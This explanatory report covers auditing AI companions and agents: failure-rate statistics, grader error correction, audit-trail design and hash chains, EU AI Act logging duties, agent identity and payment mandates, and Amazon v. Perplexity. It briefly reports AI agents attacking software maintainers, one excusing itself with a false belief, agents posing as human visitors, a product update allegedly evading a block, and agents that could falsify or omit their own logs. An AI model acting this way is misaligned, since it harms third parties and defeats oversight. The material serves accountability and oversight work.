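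SAFE-Teen divided its 32,555 conversations among 18 chatbots, each tested with and without the extra instruction. That leaves about 900 conversations per combination, too few to reliably detect rare failures. If a chatbot failed once in 5,000 conversations, a test of 900 would miss the failure about 83% of the time. Sets of single prompts have the same problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would still get a clean result 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, a public test with 313 prompts.

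A clean result still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in *n* conversations can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. The 200 clean goodbyes from Flourish are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%. For a thousand clean conversations the limit is about 0.3%, which could still mean 30,000 failures a week on a service with 10 million weekly conversations. Testers should report this limit instead of saying they found nothing.

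Testers can save effort by choosing situations that are likely to go wrong. If a failure happens in 1 of every 50 conversations about suicide, about 150 such conversations give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But the result doesn't give the failure rate in ordinary use unless the tester also knows how often such conversations occur, which usually only the provider knows. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI has a method that simulates realistic use and estimates how common a behaviour is, but it too loses precision when the behaviour is very rare.

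Sending the same message many times can reveal other failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that some messages produced a harmful reply only after 10,000 or more attempts, and proposes a way to estimate such risks with 5% of the usual number of samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each test message is to trigger the failure, then use the riskiest ones to predict what will happen with up to 1,000 times as many messages. Such forecasts depend on the test messages resembling what people will really write, which is difficult to ensure when someone has been talking to a companion for months.

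### Errors by the automated grader

Few testers can afford to pay people to read 15,000 conversations, so they usually have a language model grade them. Suppose the grader catches 90% of bad conversations (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of good ones (its specificity). If 1 conversation in 5,000 is bad, a million conversations would divide as follows.

| | Truly bad | Truly fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
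| Flagged | 180 | 9,998 | 10,178 |
| Passed | 20 | 989,802 | 989,822 |
| Total | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |

As with the crisis classifier, most alarms are false, and under 2% of the flagged conversations are bad. A tester who used the flagged share as the failure rate would report 1.02% instead of 0.02%, which is about fifty times too high.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The flagged share *q* consists of the bad conversations that the grader catches and the good ones that it wrongly flags. If *p* is the true share of bad conversations, then:

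*q* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.010178 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0002, which is the correct rate of 1 in 5,000. To use the formula, the tester needs people to label a sample of conversations to measure how often the grader is right about good conversations and how often it is right about bad ones.

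For common failures, the correction is small and fairly safe. If the same grader flagged 40% of conversations, the corrected figure would be 43.8%. For rare failures, the corrected rate depends heavily on the exact specificity. A tester who measured 99.1% instead of 99% would get a rate more than six times too high, and one who measured 98.9% would get a negative rate. To measure the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 38,000 good conversations. Mock and colleagues had clinicians review 30 conversations, which is reasonable support for a failure rate of 43% but far too few to estimate one of 0.02%.

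These problems occur with real graders. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, measured a grader's sensitivity at 87% and its specificity at 97%, and had to set the corrected rate to zero whenever the flagged share fell below 3.2%. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), which concerns agents that handle transactions, the grader flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and no formula can recover defects from a flagged share of zero. Chu and colleagues' grader found only 29% to 34% of the replies that pushed back, set limits or referred the user elsewhere, so they treat their figures for those replies as minimums.

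Grader error can also distort comparisons between products. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that if a grader is more accurate on one model's replies than on another's, applying the same correction to both can rank the wrong model higher. Liao and colleagues used one grader for every product, and their six experts reviewed the definitions it applied but not its verdicts. The gap between 92.5% and 10% is probably too large for grader error to explain, but the order of products with similar scores is less certain.

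A tester who only wants to find failures can have people read the conversations that the grader flags. In a test of 15,000 conversations, this grader would flag about 150, which would take a few days to read, and two or three of them would be truly bad. The grader would also miss some bad conversations, so the tester would need about 16,600 conversations instead of 15,000 to make up for them.

### Harms that build up slowly

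These calculations assume that a grader can read a conversation and tell whether it went badly, but a grader often can't recognise dependence from a single conversation. A companion might greet a lonely man warmly every evening for a year while he gradually stops returning his friends' calls, and a grader could still pass every reply.

Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 people who had used companions for between four months and five years. They treat growing dependence as a risk that may lead to injury over time, and argue that rules about what a companion may say cover only the most acute harms. Interviews can show how dependence develops and how people explain it to themselves, but not how common it is, especially as these participants came from Reddit forums for companion users, where people who had quit in distress may be scarce.

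Behavioural tests can look for replies that seem likely to encourage dependence. Mock and colleagues included a criterion for this, and found that failures rose by 17.6 points when the teenager declined outside help. The manipulative goodbyes are also replies of this kind. But it is still a hypothesis that such replies lead to dependence, and more simulated conversations won't settle it, because simulated users have no friendships or sleep that dependence could harm.

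A long-term study could test whether a companion's design affects how many people become dependent on it. Researchers might randomly assign willing adults to one of two versions, then measure loneliness, time with friends and difficulty stopping over six months or a year. If 3% of people became dependent on one version and 5% on the other, the study would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also have to account for people dropping out and for product updates during the study. Enrolling teenagers would be harder to justify, though they may be the group most at risk.

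Usage data would cover far more people at less cost. A provider can see who talks for five hours a day, who uses the app at 3 a.m., and who deletes it and returns the next day. Nobody has to read the chats to get this data, which limits the intrusion on privacy. But usage data alone can't distinguish dependence from enthusiasm, or show whether heavy use causes loneliness or results from it. A provider could answer part of that by giving a random half of its users a plain goodbye and comparing the two groups' hours, late-night use and survey answers over several months. An outside auditor can't run that comparison without the provider, but could ask for the results of any similar experiments the provider has already run to increase engagement.

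## What an agent must record so that its actions can be checked

Outside testers can learn a lot about a companion by talking to it, but what an agent does with other people's money and files matters more than what it says. Anyone who checks a payment after the agent has sent it depends on records.

Suppose an online shop lets an agent answer customers and issue refunds. The shop's rules allow refunds within 30 days of delivery, and staff must approve any refund over £200. A customer complains about a coffee machine that arrived 94 days ago, and the agent refunds the full £480. A week later, the shop's accountant notices the payment. To find out how it happened, she needs an audit trail, an ordered record of the agent's inputs, permissions, actions and results.

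### The fields needed to reconstruct a refund

| Field | What it would contain here | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The customer's message and the shop's standing orders to the agent | Did anyone ask for a refund, or did the agent offer one? |
| Model and prompt version | The exact model, its settings and the wording of the refund policy it received | Did last week's change to the prompt cause this, and which other refunds need checking? |
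| Data read | The order as the agent retrieved it, with the delivery date | Did the agent ignore the right date or receive a wrong one? |
| Permission | The spending limit in force at that moment | Did the agent exceed its authority, or had the shop given it too much? |
| Tool call | The exact request to the payment software, with order number and amount | Did the agent request £480, or did the software misread £48.00? |
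| Result | The payment service's response and reference number | Did the money leave, and did it leave twice? |
| Human approval | Who approved the refund, when, and what their screen showed | Did anyone approve it, and could they have noticed the date? |

The accountant often needs several fields together to find the cause of a mistake. If the order system returned the right date and the prompt contained the 30-day rule, the model made the mistake. If the order system returned a wrong date, the model may have applied the rule correctly to bad data, and a better model wouldn't help.

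An entry that reads "approved" is a poor record of approval because it doesn't show whether the employee saw the delivery date. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many of the serious failures in work people share with AI come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight, which logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't capture.

As with the email agent, the trail must also include failed attempts. If the payment software had refused the £480 refund and the agent had then sent three refunds of £160, a log of completed payments would show only three refunds within the limit.

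Nian and colleagues organise these requirements into five dimensions, each of which supplies one part of an auditor's verdict.

| Dimension | What it measures | How the shop's log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | The share of relevant actions in the record, and the share of necessary details for each | It lists a refund without the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | The share of the run's phases in the record, and how much is missing | It omits a refused first attempt |
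| Policy checkability | The share of rules that an auditor can decide from the record | It has no approval field |
| Responsibility attribution | The share of actions that an auditor can trace back to whoever started them | It names the payment tool but not the agent that called it |
| Evidence integrity | Protection against later changes, on a scale from 0 to 3 | Anyone with the database password can edit it |

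The two measures of action recoverability can differ widely. Suppose the refund involved five relevant actions, and the accountant needs four details to reconstruct each one. A log that records only the tool's name for each action scores 100% on the first measure and 25% on the second.

Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant log entry, an auditor can't decide whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds.

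### How a hash chain reveals changes

The accountant also needs to know that nobody has edited the log since the refund. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, the software stores a hash with each record and calculates it from that record and the hash before it:

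h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the i-th record and h(i) is its hash. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0).

Suppose the refund left four records: the customer's message, the order lookup, the £480 refund request and the payment service's confirmation. An employee later changes £480 to £48 in record 3. The accountant recalculates the chain from the start. Her first two hashes match the stored ones, but the third does not, so she knows something changed at record 3. The employee could also replace h(3), but the software calculated h(4) from the old h(3), so the mismatch would move to record 4.

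An employee who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every hash to the end. The new chain is consistent, but its last hash differs from the original h(4). The accountant can discover this only if she has a copy of the original h(4) from somewhere the employee couldn't reach, such as an outside timestamping service.

Deleting the newest records takes even less work. If the employee removes records 3 and 4, the hashes of records 1 and 2 still match, because no hash depends on later records. A copy of h(4) held elsewhere would again expose the deletion. The shop also has to store its latest hash elsewhere often. If it does so every hour, someone who acts quickly could still remove up to an hour of records undetected.

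If each record has a digital signature, nobody without the signing key can forge an entry. But anyone with access to the storage can still delete signed records from the end, and a shop that holds its own key can sign a rewritten log. The integrity scale in *Auditable Agents* has no protection at level 0, append-only storage at level 1, a hash chain at level 2 and signatures at level 3. The order is slightly misleading because append-only storage prevents deletion while a hash chain in an ordinary database does not, so a careful operator would use both.

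Even an unaltered chain doesn't prove that its entries are true. If an agent writes its own log, it could record a manager's approval that never happened, and the chain would preserve the false entry. The log could also be incomplete. If the agent sent a refund through a second payment account that the software doesn't log, the chain would have no gap, because the entry never existed. The accountant could find that refund only by comparing the log with a record the agent doesn't control, such as the payment service's statement.

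### A proposed format for audit trails

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for these records. The required fields include the time, the agent's identifier and version, the action's type and outcome, and the hash of the previous record. The model's name, the input and any human override are optional, so a log could follow the format and still leave several rows of the first table blank.

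For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the format requires the software to record the authorisation before the agent moves any money, then record the outcome separately. An entry written after a refund can't prove that the check came first. The software could also mislabel a late entry as an early one, so Sharif recommends timestamps from an outside source for agents at the higher levels of trust. Each timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) develops a similar idea, basing trust on a certificate produced at the moment of decision as well as on records assembled later.

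The format also allows agents to log their own actions at the two lowest trust levels. At higher levels, a separate component should write the log, such as a gateway that every request passes through, because an agent could omit or alter its own entries.

A session should end with a closing record that contains the number of records and a hash of the whole session. Sharif recommends storing that hash in a separate append-only system, which would show if someone had deleted records from the end of the session. Without that copy, an employee who deleted the last few records could blame a crash, since a crashed session also lacks a closing record.

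For privacy, the format bans raw inputs and outputs from the trail and stores hashes of them instead. This makes the trail much less useful by itself. The draft includes an example in which an agent pays someone £500 in 1.2 seconds and leaves six records. They show a check against sanctions lists, an approval and a transfer, but the payee's identity is only in a hash. An auditor who has the original payment request can confirm that it matches, but can't tell from the six records alone who received the money. The operator therefore has to keep the originals in a second system, and the audit depends on that system too.

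*Agent Audit Trail* is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is not an IETF standard, so a company that follows its format can't claim to meet one. The IETF's entry for the first version, from March 2026, lists it as Sharif's individual submission, with no working stream. The second version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires in February 2027. The IETF allows people to cite drafts only as "work in progress".

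### Whether agents can keep such records in practice

Nian and colleagues tested three tools of their own, for use before, during and after an agent's run. The first scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them rated critical. In 64% of the findings, one of the agent's tools accepted input from the model without checking it, as if the shop's refund software would pay any amount the agent requested.

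These are security weaknesses rather than missing records, so they are only indirect evidence that agents are hard to audit. Some are probably false alarms. The scanner placed 134 of them in its highest confidence tier. When the team ran a later version on another project, the personal assistant OpenClaw, automatic sorting labeled 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

The second tool, Aegis, intercepts each tool call before it runs. It checks the call against the operator's rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide, and writes a signed and chained record. It stopped all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

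Speed is therefore a poor reason not to keep records. False alarms may be a bigger burden, since at that rate a shop whose agent makes 10,000 calls a day would have about 120 to clear. The result on attacks is less informative, because the researchers chose the 48 attacks themselves and a real attacker might try something else. Aegis recorded which component made each call, but not the full chain back to the person who started the task.

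The third tool is for cases where the logs are missing. It hides a statistical signal in the wording that each agent generates, so that someone with the key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it correctly attributed 82% to 87% of tokens, the word fragments that models generate. In a harder test, with every agent's identity removed, it attributed only 21.5% to 24.5%, which is far too low to hold anyone responsible, although other methods managed at most 4.2%. The method would also do little for the shop, because a refund request contains only a few words. As Nian and colleagues acknowledge, it can't check whether an agent followed a rule or repair a log that someone has altered.

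Nobody in these experiments audited a complete system from start to finish, and all the projects were open-source. The strongest result is that producing good records takes few resources. No one has yet tested whether auditors reach correct verdicts with them.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and the deployer (the company using the system) need for monitoring.

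Article 12 doesn't list fields like those in the first table, and the appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A log could arguably satisfy Article 12 and still lack a field an auditor needs to check a particular rule.

Two other articles cover how long to keep the logs. Article 19 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*) requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26, available on SpringLex, puts the same duty on deployers. Six months may be too short, because the European Commission's AI Office has five years to act on an infringement involving the systems it supervises. The Office can order a company to retain data, but that won't recover logs the company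 has already deleted.

A system can be high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers would normally be high-risk. The refund agent and most agents that shop, book travel or answer office email probably aren't. The 2026 amendments specify that software used only for convenience, automation or service efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

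None of these logging duties apply yet. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. Many web pages still give the old date of 2 August 2026. So does the August version of Sharif's draft, which also wrongly states that Article 12(2) requires logs to follow recognised standards.

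Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Providers often replace an agent's underlying model, so whether the agent stays exempt will depend largely on whether that counts as a significant change.

### How reviewers read the records

Records are useful only if someone reads them, and nobody can read everything a busy agent does. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages, with less checking at each. A doctor approves each of the first 100 cases before the prescription goes out. Doctors review cases 101 to 500 after the prescriptions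 go out, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

Only the first stage can stop a bad prescription from reaching a patient. The later stages can reveal a pattern and lead the company or the state to intervene. Even if doctors found nothing wrong in all 500 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 0.6%, by the rule of three. A weekly sample is weaker still, because if 1% of prescriptions were bad and doctors read 20 a week, they would see a bad one in only about 18% of weeks.

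The Utah Department of Commerce has set explicit pass marks for another pilot, in which the company Legion's system renews prescriptions. Doctors must agree with the system in more than 98% of the first 250 cases, which they review before the prescriptions go to pharmacies, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Random samples are then reviewed monthly. A system that doctors disagreed with 3% of the time would still have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage. It would almost certainly fail the second, but only after pharmacies had received about 30 disputed prescriptions.

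An agent can also meet a single pass mark despite a weakness with one type of drug. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a third pilot in which doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then about 10% of prescriptions at random.

How much doctors' agreement with the system shows depends on the records they read. If the system failed to ask a patient about pregnancy, a doctor who reads only the answers it collected might approve the same prescription. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla responsible for monitoring its own system, but allows it to give de-identified patient data to state-vetted outside auditors, who may be able to check some of this.

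The shop could use the same stages for refunds, with some changes. Someone should review every refund over £200, because a random sample would miss most of the expensive mistakes. The shop should also draw its sample from the payment service's statement instead of the agent's log, so that the sample can include refunds missing from the log.

### Why a model's written reasoning is weak evidence

A reviewer who finds a bad refund will want to know why the agent issued it. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. For the coffee machine, the model might have written that the customer had been loyal for six years and deserved an exception. This reasoning is more text from the same model and need not match the process that led to the refund, though the accountant could easily mistake it for the explanation. If the customer had also threatened to post a bad review, the threat could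 have made the model more likely to issue the refund without appearing in its written reasoning.

An explanation the model gives a week later is even weaker evidence. The model doesn't remember the calculation that produced the refund, so it writes a plausible explanation from whatever the log contains. Written reasoning can also rest on a convenient falsehood, as when Mythos 5 justified its attack on the software maintainer by claiming that he was part of a simulation. A reader can't tell whether the model attacked because it believed this or came up with the belief to excuse the attack.

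An agent's reasoning is still worth keeping, because it sometimes reveals a plan outright and often suggests what to investigate. Sharif's format stores only an optional hash of it. Auditors can later use the hash to confirm that nobody rewrote the reasoning, but not to determine whether the reasoning caused the agent's action.

The accountant can get better evidence by replaying the case. She gives the same model the same prompt and data 50 times with the threat included and 50 times without it. If the agent issues the refund in 40 of the first set and 4 of the second, the threat affected its decision, whatever the reasoning contained. A single replay would prove little, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Järviniemi and colleagues used a similar method when they replayed the UK AISI incident with extra statements in the model's notes. The method requires the full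 input and the exact model version, so it fails if the shop didn't record them or the provider has withdrawn the model.

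## How platforms tie an agent's action to a responsible person

Suppose an online shop receives an order at three in the morning from a customer's account, with the right password and through what looks like an ordinary browser. The customer may have placed the order herself, her AI assistant may have placed it while she slept, or a thief's program may have used her account. The shop's log would look the same in each case, so even with an accurate log, the shop can't tell who was responsible unless the request itself contains some proof.

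Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization establishes what they may do. In delegation, one party gives another some of its authority. If the customer gives her assistant her password, the shop authenticates her and never learns that the assistant exists. The assistant can then do anything the account can do, including changing the delivery address, and nothing shows that she meant to delegate only the purchase of one bicycle.

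A program can identify itself to a website with a user-agent string, a short text that browsers send with each request. But a program can send any text, so the string identifies only agents whose makers want websites to recognise them. A digital signature on the request is stronger evidence, because only the holder of the agent's private key can produce one, and the website can check it with the matching public key.

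### One purchase through a chain of agents

Suppose the customer asks her assistant to buy a child's bicycle for up to £150. The assistant asks another company's price-comparison agent to find one, and that agent deals with the shop. Two proposals together cover most of this chain. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), users sign "mandates" that set out what an agent may buy. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an Internet-Draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), describes how each party could record the authority it passes on. In the steps below, the delegation record follows the draft and the rest follows AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*.

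1. The assistant drafts two mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. They contain the £150 limit, an expiry time and the assistant's public key. The customer reads them on a screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model involved, and signs them.
2. The assistant gives the price-comparison agent permission to search and request a quote, but not to pay. A delegation record names both agents, the permission and when it expires.
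3. The price-comparison agent finds a bicycle for £139. The shop signs a checkout, which lists the item and the price, and the agent passes it back.
4. The assistant signs a second pair of mandates for this exact checkout, tied to it by a hash. It sends them out with the pair that the customer signed.
5. The company that holds her card details checks the payment against her limits and releases a payment credential. The shop checks the purchase against her limits too, and its payment processor checks that the credential covers this checkout.
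6. The shop and the payment processor return signed receipts.

AP2 requires ordinary code to run the checks in step 5, so they would fail if the bicycle cost £180, however persuasive the assistant's reasons were. When the customer is present, she can sign the final checkout herself instead of relying on general limits.

The mandates are weaker evidence of what the customer wanted than they seem. The assistant writes them, so if it misunderstands her and she signs without reading, the shop receives a validly signed mandate for something she never wanted. AP2 also lets a shop accept a signature from an approved agent provider instead of the customer, and the shop then relies on the provider's word that she consented. If the assistant buys a £139 bicycle in the wrong size, it has still stayed within her limits, because they didn't specify a size.

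One of AP2's safeguards also seems weak. To stop an agent from buying several things with one mandate, the protocol forbids it to present another until it receives a rejection of the last. This relies on the shopping agent to follow the rule, yet AP2 elsewhere treats that agent as a potential attacker, so the payment company would be wise to check for reuse itself.

AP2 does not yet cover handing a mandate from one shopping agent to another. In the example, the assistant itself therefore has to sign and pay, and only the delegation record covers the price-comparison agent.

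Kühlewind and Birkholz give an example of why longer chains of agents need such records. A user asks her agent for a cheap flight. It contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Each agent's log might record only that it did what the previous agent asked. In their design, the user's software, every agent and every outside service keep separate records that share a trace identifier, so an auditor can reconstruct the chain. If the user's agent passed on the word "cheap" and the agency's agent left it out, the agency is at fault. The auditor would need the messages between the agents as well as the permissions, because a permission to book flights may not include the instruction to find a cheap one.

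Permissions should shrink or stay the same at each link in the delegation chain. The first version of the draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), includes sample records that show how an auditor might check this. In one, an agent holds a token that lets it write to a calendar. In another, the same agent gives a sub-agent permission to send email for 29 minutes. The samples are only illustrations, and the agent might hold a second token, but an auditor would have to ask where the permission to send email came from.

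The design can't handle a shop that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude, as its authors acknowledge. It is also far from being a standard. Kühlewind, who works at Ericsson, and backers including a Microsoft employee asked the IETF for a session to form a working group. The IETF declined on 6 July 2026, according to its history of the request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. The two authors still published their second version in September.

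### Identifiers and what providers disclose

A signature shows that whoever holds a key made a request, but someone still has to connect the key to a person or company. For payments, a bank has usually done this already, but often nobody has done it for an agent that posts on a forum or emails a stranger.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The paper compares this to identifying a particular Boeing 747, which also gives access to information about other aircraft of that type. Someone dealing with an agent could look up its safety certifications or find out whom to contact to shut it down. Such a contact could have helped the maintainer of matplotlib, whom an autonomous agent publicly attacked. Chan and colleagues think identifiers make most sense where an agent moves money or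 contacts real people, which would exclude most harmless uses.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started with agents inside companies. In February 2026 it published a concept paper on how existing identity and authorization standards might apply to them, and launched a wider initiative on agent standards. Singapore's IMDA gave more direct advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026. It recommends that a company give each agent its own identity and link it to a supervising agent, a person or a department. The framework is voluntary, and a company that follows it can trace its own agents without disclosing anything to the websites they visit.

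In *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Staufer, Feng and colleagues collected public information on 30 prominent agents and wrote to their developers. They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. These figures measure disclosure rather than safety, because a developer may run tests it doesn't publish. At least six agents used browser labels and network addresses that made them look like human visitors. This is more troubling for accountability, because a website can't hold anyone responsible for an agent that it mistakes for a person.

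### Platforms as rule-makers

App stores and large websites can impose stricter requirements than those in a voluntary framework, because they control access to users. In Bovens's terms, a platform can be a forum with real sanctions, since it can remove an app or block an agent without going to court.

Google Play requires apps built around AI chatbots to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. Since November 2025, Apple has required developers to tell users when an app shares their personal data with another company's AI and to get their permission. Apple also revised its age ratings that year and told developers to take chatbots into account when answering the questionnaire that determines an app's rating. These rules give every companion app on the stores a named developer and a minimum standard. But they depend heavily on developers' own answers and on reports from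 users, and a teenager attached to his companion may never report it.

Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of its site, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that obeys both rules can look at products but can't log in to buy them. Identifying itself therefore doesn't help the agent make a purchase, and it makes the agent easier to block.

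### Amazon v. Perplexity

That conflict led to a lawsuit over Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with an optional shopping agent. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that its agents were not allowed to use Amazon's store. Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string that would have revealed the agent and allowed Amazon to block it. Amazon alleged in its November 2025 complaint that it had put up a technical barrier that August and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to evade it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string.

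Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' accounts while the case continued. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (opinion by Judge Smith, 2026).

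The decision depended on how the agent works. The Comet browser runs on the customer's computer, and only the browser communicates with Amazon. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. "Whoever" means a person or company, and the court treated the agent as a tool. It concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, uses that tool to access Amazon. It also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

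The ruling attributes the agent's access to the customer, but only under these two laws and on these facts. Smith did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, or whether a company with more control over its agent might itself count as entering the site. The court also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

The law firm WSGR concludes from the ruling that agent makers should avoid connecting their own servers directly to other companies' websites. This is sensible legal advice, but it could make accountability harder. The ruling gives companies a reason to build agents that work through the customer's own browser, and those agents are among the hardest for a shop to tell apart from the customer.

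Amazon asked for a rehearing in August, and the appeals court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law instead of hacking law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. That accusation could matter a good deal because the appeals court limited its decision to the record it had.

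Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement over login details from the companies' statements, but an auditor with access to Muse's code and storage probably could.

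### Whether such rules shut out competitors

Perplexity argued on appeal that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and show customers more advertising, according to Atkins (2026), *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. Amazon does have its own shopping agents, and one of its complaints about outside agents is commercial rather than safety-related, namely that they bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, treats the dispute as one over who owns the relationship with the customer.

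Amazon replies in its rehearing request that website owners are best placed to guard against agents that go wrong inside their systems (MLex, 2026). It also compares agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. An agent with a customer's password could do a lot of damage, but Amazon's evidence of the risk was thin. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's.

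Both sides have a point because Amazon's terms combine two rules. Requiring an agent to identify itself helps a shop find the responsible party when something goes wrong. Excluding every agent that identifies itself protects the shop's own agent from competition and rewards agents that hide. A regulator could keep the first rule and restrict the second, for example by requiring a dominant shop to admit identified agents that meet published security conditions. Agent makers would then have a reason to identify themselves that Perplexity did not have.

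### Whether identifiers end anonymous use

People can browse most shops and read most websites without giving a name. If every agent had a permanent identifier linked to its user, websites could combine their records and track that user from a pharmacy to a political forum. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the identifiers in their design create this risk. Even without names, the trace can reveal how many parties took part in a task and how they were connected.

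They suggest giving an agent a different identifier for each service, so that the pharmacy and the forum can't match their records. Before a request leaves its systems, a company could also replace the earlier part of the chain with a meaningless code and keep the key for a later investigation. Another Internet-Draft, *Agent Identity Architecture* (2026), also aims to link agents to a responsible human without global identifiers. For payments, AP2 similarly has the agent reveal only the customer's limits that are needed for a particular purchase.

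With these measures, a shop could deal with an agent without knowing the customer's name and still have a way to trace her after a fraud. She would be pseudonymous rather than anonymous, because the company that holds the key to the code could identify her, by choice or under a court order, and so could a thief who stole the key. This loss of anonymity seems reasonable for an agent that spends money or writes to strangers, since the people it deals with may need someone to answer for it. It is much harder to justify for an agent that only reads public pages, because such an agent does little that anyone must answer for, and a list of what someone reads can reveal a lot about them.

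## How much access, data and computing power an auditor needs

Even when it is clear which company is responsible for a companion or agent, an auditor can judge the system only on what the company lets her examine. In most of the outside tests of companions, the testers only sent messages and read the replies. Auditors often ask for more and companies often refuse, so it matters which questions auditors can answer with each kind of access.

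### What each kind of access reveals

A language model writes one token at a time. It turns the conversation so far into numbers, passes them through many layers of calculation, and ends with a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one of those tokens.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by how much an auditor can see. With black-box access, she sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's output probabilities. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers adjusted in training) and its activations (the numbers each layer calculates). "Outside-the-box" access covers how the company built and runs the system. The table applies these kinds of access to an AI companion.

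| Access | What the auditor gets | A question she can't answer with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Messages and replies | Does the character encourage a user who wants to hurt himself? (Public documents alone can't settle this.) |
| Output probabilities | The probability of each possible next token | How likely was a harmful reply that never appeared in the test? |
| Internal activations | The numbers calculated on the way to a reply | Did the model pick up that the user was a child before it continued the romance? |
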